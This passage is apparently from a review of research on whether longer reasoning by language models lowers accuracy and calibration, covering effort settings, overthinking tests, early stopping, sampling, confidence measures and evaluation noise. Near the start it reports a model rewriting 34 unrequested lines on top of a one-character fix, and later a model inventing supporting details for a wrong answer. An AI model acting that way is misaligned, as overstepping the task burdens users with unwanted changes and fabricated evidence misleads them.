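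At high effort, Opus 5 tended to do more than the task required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of the benchmark. The model fixed a problem on the lowest setting by changing one character, but on "xhigh" it solved the same problem and also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task restored performance on most of the affected tasks, and concluded that limited ability is not the main cause of the decline. That seems right, since Opus 5 could still fix the bug after reasoning for longer. But Anthropic published only the scores without the instruction, so the size of the recovery is unknown. A user who didn't think to add the instruction would also still have to review 34 unwanted lines.

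LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, which copies Cognition's data, shows that a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored highest at medium effort, with 54.6%. A leaderboard would not show either model's decline above medium effort, because Cognition runs each model at every available effort level but reports only its best score.

On some other tests, models also score highest below the maximum reasoning setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally listed "max" as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, but a correction two days later changed this to "high".

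### Which tasks are most at risk

Longer reasoning is most likely to hurt on easy tasks, because a model that is nearly always right without much reasoning can get much worse but only slightly better. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems in a mathematics test, and at about 7,500 to 8,000 on the hardest. Often, longer reasoning takes more time without changing the result. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) gave a mid-tier model two small tasks at three effort levels. The model got full marks in all 18 runs, but at high effort it took about 50% longer than at low effort on one task, and a third longer on the other.

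One explanation for the early peak is that every step of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work that accounts for the inverted U in this way, although the paper itself puts the blame on the limits of the model's attention. Suppose that each step has a probability *q* of finding the solution, if the model has not found it yet, and a probability *e* of introducing an error that the model never corrects. After *n* steps,

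$$\text{accuracy}=\bigl[1-(1-q)^n\bigr]\,(1-e)^n$$

The first factor rises toward 1 as the model gets more chances to find the solution. The second keeps shrinking. With *e* = 1%, an easy problem (*q* = 70%) and a hard one (*q* = 20%) give:

| Steps | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 35% |
| 4 | **95%** | 57% |
| 14 | 87% | **83%** |
| 40 | 67% | 67% |

Using the best length for the hard problem lowers the score on the easy one by 8 points. Real models catch some of their own mistakes, so their curves may fall more slowly than this, or not at all. By the same formula, a more capable model, with a higher *q*, should peak at a shorter length, and *The Deterministic Horizon* cites evidence that the best length shrinks as models become more capable.

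Misleading material in a question is another warning sign, but irrelevant information alone is not enough to make longer reasoning reduce accuracy. Gema and colleagues found no decline on arithmetic benchmarks including GSM-IC, which consists of school problems with irrelevant sentences added. Those problems still require a calculation, whereas the fruit question requires none but includes distracting numbers that a model could calculate with. Making a simple question look complicated may do more harm than the distraction itself.

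Whether the model can check its ideas against something also matters. When models had no examples, their predictions of grades got worse with longer reasoning, but having some examples mostly prevented this. Programming allows a stronger check because a model can run its code. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Luna ran the test suite five times as often as at its default setting, and it solved tickets in 16 of 60 runs, up from none.

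Reasoning for longer also can't supply a missing fact. Saxton quotes a study by the company FutureSearch of more than 150 web research tasks, in which three of four leading models got "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more" at higher effort. According to FutureSearch, the hard part was finding the information, and more reasoning did not help with that.

Researchers identified all of these features by explaining declines they had already found, and none applies to every model. Mathematical distractors that misled Claude Opus 4 had almost no effect on o3. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's training method determines its "reasoning horizon", so some models can use long reasoning on hard problems while others do better with short reasoning regardless of difficulty.

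Models can also go wrong by repeatedly switching to a new line of reasoning before developing the last one. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a study of this "underthinking", in which models' wrong answers used 225% more tokens than their right ones. A long response can therefore contain little sustained reasoning.

Developers therefore have to measure which reasoning setting works best for each model and kind of task. Anthropic's prompting guide *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示* advises starting at "high" and testing all the other levels on one's own tasks. It recommends this even for people who have already run such tests with Fable 5, because the same level name doesn't correspond to the same amount of thinking in both models.

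## Is the length of the reasoning itself the cause?

A confused model may write more and also make more mistakes. Long answers would then be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning did no harm. In this invented example, a model attempts one question 100 times:

| Kind of attempt | Number | Length | Right if cut off at 1,000 tokens | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 80 | 1,000 tokens | 90% | 90% |
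| Confused | 20 | 4,000 tokens | 10% | 30% |

The long attempts do much worse than the short ones, but the extra 3,000 tokens tripled the long attempts' accuracy. Cutting every attempt off at 1,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 78% to 74%.

### Which comparisons this undermines

Comparing answers to different questions is the weakest method, because hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Gema and colleagues avoided this problem in their natural setup by ranking answers to the same question by length, but the model's confusion during an attempt could still cause both longer reasoning and errors. *Re²* (2026) reports signs of this. Across 128 attempts at each problem, longer attempts were less accurate, typically because the model made an early mistake and did not recover.

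Assigning a reasoning budget is a better test, because the researcher sets the length. In the controlled setup, Gema and colleagues averaged all the answers given under the same budget, so a confused answer that ran long still counted toward its assigned budget. Confusion is therefore a poor explanation for Claude Opus 4's decline on the fruit-counting questions. But the models followed the requested budgets only loosely, and telling a model to think harder may suggest that a simple question is difficult.

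A budget curve can also mislead if it covers only the attempts still running at each point. Suppose three of four attempts have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the remaining attempts drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two effects:

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\text{change in the answers}+\text{change in which attempts remain}$$

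The first term compares the same attempts at two budgets. To measure it, they asked small reasoning models for an answer every 512 tokens, on a separate copy so that the original reasoning could continue undisturbed. These are the changes, in percentage points, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy among unfinished attempts | Due to changed answers | Due to which attempts remained |
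|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

For three of these models, the curve fell even though the answers were getting better. The AIME study by Zhou, Ling and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping every question in the average at every budget.

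### The prefix test

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the moment when a single attempt first reaches the right answer. Their test has four steps:

1. The model writes its full reasoning and a final answer.
2. The researchers split the reasoning at line breaks and cut it after each step, and also before the first one.
3. To each shortened version, or prefix, they add a sentence such as "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which makes the model answer immediately.
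4. They find the shortest prefix that gives the right answer, then check whether the final answer is still right.

If a model reaches a right answer during its reasoning and its final answer is also right, any further reasoning was harmless, or "verbose", overthinking. If the final answer is wrong, it was harmful overthinking. The harmful rate is the share of all questions on which the model reaches a right answer and then loses it.

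They also calculated the accuracy of ideal stopping, which ends each attempt at its first right answer. On questions about images, the largest gain was 23.3 points, for the model R1-VL on MathVision (the paper's summary says 21). Two models that worked on text alone gained about as much or more:

| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | With ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA (science) | 55.8% | 77.9% |
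| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so those figures are rough. The gains and the harmful rates measure the same thing, because ideal stopping turns exactly the harmful cases into right answers. On GPQA, for example, Qwen3 gains 22.1 points and has a harmful rate of 22.1%.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another model compare the last correct prefix with the full reasoning in 4,842 harmful cases from the image tests. It attributed most of them to misread images or faulty logic. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any combination of model and test.

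### Lucky hits

Nobody can use ideal stopping in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also rewards luck. If a model guesses independently among four options ten times, the chance that at least one guess is right is

$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 94\%$$

A model that knew nothing would get its last guess right only 25% of the time, yet the prefix test would report a gain of 69 points. Real forced answers are not independent, since each prefix contains the previous one. But the two text models averaged at least 125 steps per question on GPQA, so they had many chances to be right by luck.

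Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess is often right. But they found that, among questions a model got right at some point, the harmful share was lower for multiple-choice questions (0.11) than for free-form ones (0.24).

This makes blind guessing an unlikely explanation, but a model can also give different plausible answers on different tries. If it gives the right one 30% of the time, ten independent tries will include it 97% of the time, even on a free-form question. In one of the paper's examples, a count of bricks changed from 6 to 5. The free-form questions may also have been harder.

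Asking for several answers at each point is a better way to rule out luck. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, collected eight answers at each randomly chosen point in the reasoning. Accuracy sometimes fell at later points by more than their statistical model of random variation predicted, so some of the losses are real. They also found that a model may go on reasoning inside its answer after a forced stop. A right answer after a forced stop therefore doesn't prove that the model had already solved the problem when it was stopped.

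### How often continuing loses a right answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin measured the loss more directly. They found 379 points at which R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B first gave a right answer to a MATH-500 problem, regardless of how the attempt ended. They let the model continue four times from each point.

Continuing the reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points where reasoning was continued, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original attempt had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% at the other points.

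Ideal stopping gained only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter version, about a tenth of the gains that Caldarella and colleagues found for text models. Much of this gap remains unexplained. Asking for an answer every 512 tokens instead of after every line leaves fewer chances to catch a lucky correct answer, but halving the interval to 256 tokens raised the number of harmful cases only from 5 to 7 in 240 attempts. Harder questions don't fully explain the gap either, since the smaller model's harmful rate was still 3.8% on OlympiadBench, where it got just under half the problems right.

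Forced answers can also make a model look more unstable than it is. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted into the reasoning a sentence that claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterward, but 94% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning, almost the same as without the inserted sentence.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked the answers that models proposed in their own reasoning instead of forcing them to answer. Across eight models and five mathematics tests, more than 90% of revisions left the answer unchanged. Reasoning after the first proposed answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. In ordinary mathematics, then, further reasoning mostly repeats the answer and helps slightly on average, though it does harm on some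 problems.

### Mistakes that stay in view

The content of long reasoning predicts errors better than its length. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 attempts at each question from ten models. Longer attempts at the same question were usually less accurate, but the share of steps spent on abandoned approaches predicted accuracy more strongly and consistently than length did. *Know When to Stop* (2026) also reports that explicit changes of strategy were more than four times as common in wrong attempts.

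Feng and colleagues then tested whether these abandoned approaches cause errors. They took 240 attempts that had ended wrong, cut each one off after a failed approach, and let the model continue with that approach kept, deleted or summarized. This table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer:

| Model | Failed approach edited | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
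| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed approach helped in every case, which suggests that a bad idea can keep causing errors after the model has rejected it. But all these attempts had ended in wrong answers, so their failed approaches were probably more damaging than usual. In a successful attempt, trying an approach that fails may help by ruling it out.

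### Does longer reasoning only spread out the answers?

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, offer a different explanation, in which longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied without making its reasoning better. They illustrate it with numerical answers that follow a normal distribution and a reward that is highest at the right value. If the answers center on a point at distance *D* from that value, the expected reward is

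$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2S}\right),\qquad S=\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2+\sigma_{\text{reward}}^2$$

where each σ is a standard deviation. When the center is far from the right value, more spread helps at first because some answers land closer to it. The reward peaks at *S* = *D*², and further spread puts too many answers elsewhere. When the center is already right, any extra spread hurts. With σ for the reward set to 1:

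| Spread of answers (σ) | Reward if the center is 3 away | Reward if the center is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2.8 | **0.081** | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues made three small models reason for longer by adding "Wait" each time a model was about to stop. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B's accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at about 6,100.

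Rising entropy is weak evidence of the cause, because answers usually become more varied when a model that was mostly right starts making different mistakes. Spreading answers around the same center also would not improve the most common answer, yet Zhou, Rong and Lin found that continued reasoning raised majority-vote accuracy by 12 points after they corrected for which attempts remained. Greater spread also doesn't explain why models would settle on a particular distractor, as they did in the fruit question. It is a more plausible explanation for models that researchers force to continue than for models that stop on their own.

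### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model tends to reason past a right answer, stopping it sooner might help. Caldarella and colleagues tried a simple rule that ends the reasoning once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
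| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The researchers report that early stopping cut harmless overthinking by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind. The apparent increase in the harmful rate is doubtful, and the drop in accuracy is easier to trust. By the researchers' definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions for which the model reached a right answer at some point in its attempt, and shortening an attempt cannot raise that share. Yet the sums are 76.6%, 82.7% and 77.3%, so the figures cannot all follow the definition if they come from the same attempts.

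Early stopping can lower accuracy by cutting the model off before it corrects a wrong answer, which *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) calls a premature exit. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested 44 versions of stopping rules on their smaller model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Kang and colleagues saved 24.5% of reasoning tokens with their own rule, but accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. On this evidence, early stopping saves computation but doesn't make answers more reliable.

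### Several short attempts, or one with less memory

Parallel sampling divides the token budget of one long attempt among several separate attempts and takes the most common answer, so an error in one attempt cannot carry over to the others. Ghosal and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B on GSM8K with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Parallel sampling raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal attempt, while forcing one attempt to continue lowered it by 11.8 points.

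The resulting gap of about 22 points overstates the advantage of parallel sampling, because a developer would not normally force a model to continue for 16,000 tokens on a school problem. The gain over a normal attempt is a fairer comparison, but parallel sampling used about 40 times as many tokens to achieve it. Voting also works only if errors differ. With two possible answers and five independent attempts, a model that is right 60% of the time improves to 68%, but one that is right 40% of the time drops to 32%. If the same distractor leads most attempts to the wrong answer, voting will make the error more consistent.

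A method called Min-Seek, from *Thinking Long, but Short*, keeps one long line of reasoning but limits what the model can see. After the first full attempt at a problem, the model writes one revision after another. It keeps access to the question, its first attempt and only the shortest revision so far, on the theory that long revisions are more likely to contain mistakes. The researchers compared this with ordinary forced continuation on five tests, setting each model's normal accuracy to 1:

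| Model | Best result with forced continuation | Min-Seek with 100 or more revisions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.069 | 1.137 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 1.090 | Just above 1.095 |

Forced continuation did best with at most two revisions and became unstable with many more, while Min-Seek remained stable. For the larger model, Min-Seek's final accuracy is barely higher, so its main advantage is that a developer doesn't need to find the right number of revisions.

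Min-Seek's stability suggests that a long sequence of revisions does little harm if the model cannot see most of them. But Min-Seek removes both old mistakes and a lot of text, so we can't tell which of the two caused the original decline. The researchers ran each setting only once and did not compare Min-Seek with parallel sampling.

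## Does longer reasoning inflate confidence?

Longer reasoning can change a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. If confidence rises faster than accuracy, users will find wrong answers harder to spot. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they use "overconfidence" to refer to several different measurements.

### Predicting how confident experts are

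Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel labels its confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the model had to predict the hidden label. A second test used the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of the evidence that substances and other exposures cause cancer.

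The model's average prediction for the climate statements was 6% above the experts' average without reasoning and 21.3% above it with a budget of 384 tokens. For carcinogens, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate labels rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with very short reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens.

This test measures how well the model predicts experts' confidence, which differs from calibration in the usual sense. If experts have medium confidence in a statement and the model predicts "high", it has made a mistake about the experts. It might have been 95% or only 40% sure of that prediction, and the researchers did not ask. With a little reasoning, the model predicted higher confidence labels, but it may have been no more certain that they were right.

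### Questions missed at every setting

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini how confident they were in their answers on five benchmarks, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On questions that a model got wrong at all three levels, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE is simply the average stated confidence. The models did become surer of wrong answers. But choosing only missed questions leaves out every answer that longer reasoning corrected, and every right answer that deserved more confidence. In this invented example, a model states 80% confidence in everything at low effort and 87% at high effort:

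| Questions | Number | ECE, low effort | ECE, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at both levels | 20 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Corrected at high effort | 20 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Right at both levels | 60 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| All | 100 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Mei and colleagues found that calibration, averaged over all questions, improved with more reasoning effort. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. The exception was SimpleQA's factual questions, where accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

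### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) also found problems with factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 models, without web search, on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Their hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, which is defined differently from the rate that AA-Omniscience reports.

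More reasoning rarely made the models much more accurate, but it often made them answer more questions. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. If a model attempts more questions but gets no more of them right, each extra attempt adds a wrong answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at lower effort.

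In two models, wrong answers fell instead, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, again mainly because their willingness to answer changed. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

Zhao and colleagues read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to collect support for what one already believes. In one example, the model was asked when a researcher had received an honor. It gave up at low effort, but at high effort it invented supporting details and moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

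The study also found that wrong answers first appeared proportionally earlier in longer reasoning, 17% of the way through at high effort compared with 46% at low effort. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model's reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer probably appeared about three times later when measured in tokens. The made-up details are better evidence, though they come from a reading of examples, and the study did not record how confident the models were.

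### The limit on what reasoning can recall

Zhao and colleagues also give a reason why accuracy stalls. Without search, everything a model writes comes from its weights and the question. Reasoning can bring out information that the weights contain, but it can't add any. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model holds an amount of information *I* about which is right, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

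$$\Pr(\text{not right})\;\ge\;1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that the model never saw in training, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. A blind guess fails 99.7% of the time, so this bound is loose. The formula doesn't include the length of the reasoning. It also doesn't imply that hallucinations must increase, because the model could decline to answer.

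Longer reasoning can improve accuracy when the model can search for facts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

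Lacombe and colleagues found an even larger gain from search, which raised accuracy on the climate labels to 88%. But the climate reports print each label right after its statement, so the search may have retrieved the labels themselves.

### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models, each of about 32 billion parameters, to versions not trained for long reasoning. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three metrics used, which were ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

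Higher accuracy doesn't explain R1-Distill-Qwen 32B's better calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it was right 72.7% of the time and its counterpart 71.8%, but its expected calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the counterpart. The counterpart put more than 80% of its answers in two high confidence levels.

Up to six of the 36 comparisons are in doubt. All 16 of the main figures printed for Qwen3's reasoning mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error. Qwen3 should otherwise be the cleanest comparison, because it can reason at length or not with the same weights.

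Yoon and colleagues also cut each model's reasoning at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level at that point. Calibration improved steadily through the reasoning of the reasoning models, but not through that of the others. They then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen 32B's reasoning on TriviaQA and asked again:

| Reasoning the model could see | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
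| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reflection on its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the alternatives were removed from the reasoning, the remaining text argued only for the final answer, and expected calibration error (ECE) was no better than with no reasoning. This is consistent with gpt-oss-20b inventing evidence in its reasoning. Calibration may depend on whether the model considers other answers or only builds a case for one. Adding "Wait" to force even longer reasoning did not reliably improve calibration further.

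Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, reached a similar conclusion on problems with many valid solutions, such as listing every timetable without conflicts. Models that reasoned briefly found few of the solutions but were confident they had found them all. Models that reasoned at length found more and were less confident. But two of the three comparisons were between models with different weights, so differences in training may account for part of the effect.

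### Is a moderate budget the worst?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a little reasoning commits a model to its first idea, while much more reasoning lets it escape. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions and varied the instructions about how much to reason:

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
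| None | 46% | 0.044 | 0.493 |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 0.104 | 0.249 |
| Step by step | 65% | 0.050 | 0.336 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 74% | 0.015 | 0.245 |

Calibration, as measured by ECE, was worst with brief reasoning and best with the longest. But at least one ECE in the table is smaller than the gap in the last column, which is impossible if both columns describe the same answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap but not in ECE. The gap shows the most overconfidence with no reasoning, and about the same amount with brief reasoning as with the longest. Only 42% of responses across the whole study were usable, and responses may be less likely to be usable when the model is unsure. These results are too weak to show that miscalibration peaks between no reasoning and the longest reasoning.

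### Intervals in place of percentages

A model can also express confidence as a range. If it gives many 90% intervals, about 90% of them should contain the true value. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked for such intervals around forecasts, for example of the 2025 shortfall in the supply of silver. This is how often they contained the true value:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
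|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

All four models were overconfident, but more reasoning effort reduced the overconfidence in three of them. Those three also improved on a score that penalizes wide intervals, so they did more than widen their intervals. GPT-5.1's drop at high effort is small enough to be due to chance.

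*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic et al., 2026) tested nine reasoning models on population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but had no significant effect on how often they contained the true value.

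### What could reconcile these results

Unanswered questions can distort a comparison as much as selecting only the questions a model got wrong. In Hobor and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its token budget at low effort and failed to answer 89% of the questions. The few it did answer were probably easier, so the rise in its typical error from 6% at low effort to 24% at high effort probably overstates any harm from reasoning.

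*Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter R1 model became more confident in its correct answers to 30 hard mathematics problems as its reasoning budget grew. But when the model answered only above a high confidence threshold, a larger budget could lower the accuracy of the answers it gave, probably because its answers to harder problems began to pass the threshold.

**The measure of confidence** matters too. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. They scored how well each measure puts right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. These are the scores for versions of Qwen3-VL 8B on visual mathematics:

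| Measure | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Once the reasoning reaches "2 inches", the answer "2 inches" is easy to predict, whether or not it is right. Token probability then measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning. To test this, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability. On a set of general questions about images, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

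Agreement among answers did not always score better with reasoning. On photographs of pets, its score fell from 0.53 to 0.26, and reasoning also made the model slightly less accurate.

Mei and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both relied on stated confidence, so how confidence was measured can't explain why they came to different conclusions. The kind of question explains more. Reasoning improved calibration on science problems and forecasts, where a model can work toward an answer, but worsened it or had no effect on SimpleQA and population statistics.

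But TriviaQA also tests recall, so recall alone is not the problem. The difference may be how much relevant information the model has learned. The models in that study answered about three quarters of the trivia questions correctly, so their reasoning could bring up real evidence for or against an answer. On SimpleQA, a model often has almost no information about the fact in question, so its reasoning has little to draw on except its own guesses.

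### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nearly all of these studies vary several things at once. A better test would give one model with fixed weights the same questions at every reasoning budget. The questions would include problems to work out, facts the model partly knows and facts it doesn't know, all with checkable answers. The model could mark answers it would rather withhold, but it would have to answer every question so that none dropped out of the results at low budgets.

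At each reasoning budget, the researchers would collect several answers per question. They would record the model's stated confidence, how often its answers agreed, and the probability it assigned to the answer, both with mentions of the answer hidden and with them visible. They would identify hard questions from a separate set of attempts at the lowest budget, so that later corrections still counted. For statements with expert labels, they would ask the model to predict the label and state its confidence in that prediction. Some runs would add web search.

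| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | ECE grows with the budget only on facts the model doesn't know, and search prevents it |
| Token probability follows the reasoning | Answer probability rises for right and wrong answers alike, while agreement still separates them |
| Selection of missed questions | Confidence rises on answers that stay wrong, but ECE over all questions does not |
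| Experts' labels instead of correctness | Predicted labels move upward, but the model's confidence in them still matches its accuracy |

Several of these could be true together. One more condition would test whether length itself matters by removing the alternatives from the reasoning, as Yoon and colleagues did, and adding neutral text to restore the original length. If calibration still gets worse, the cause is one-sided reasoning and not the number of tokens.

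## How can a real decline be told from noise?

Many of the declines described so far are only a few points, and a model's score can move that far by chance. To recognize a real decline, a developer needs to know how much the score would vary if the model had not changed.

### Where the noise comes from

A benchmark is a sample of the questions it could have contained. If a model would get 70% of all such questions right, its score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a random 1,000 of them and 8.4 points on a random 30. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples increased from 36 to 500.

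Models also usually choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score between these two sources:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance between questions}+\text{average variance between answers to one question}$$

Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question half the time. Both average 50% and have the same total variance, but the first gets an identical score on every rerun. A training curve reuses the same questions at every checkpoint, so it shows none of the variance between questions, and even a smooth curve might look different with another set.

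A model that always picks the most probable token can still give different answers to the same question. GPUs round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order changes with the hardware and with how many questions the GPUs process together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks and therefore everything that follows. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen 7B across these combinations had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024 and 1 point on MATH-500. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy barely varied.

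Training itself is also partly random. For instance, the order of the examples depends on a starting number called a seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scores of three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which was larger than the effect of any change in data or method tested. With only three runs, that estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports much less variation in RL on programming tasks, about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

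Scores also fluctuate within a training run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points among the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters.

### Comparing the same questions

Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Later checkpoint right | Later checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
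| Earlier checkpoint right | 640 | 60 |
| Earlier checkpoint wrong | 40 | 260 |

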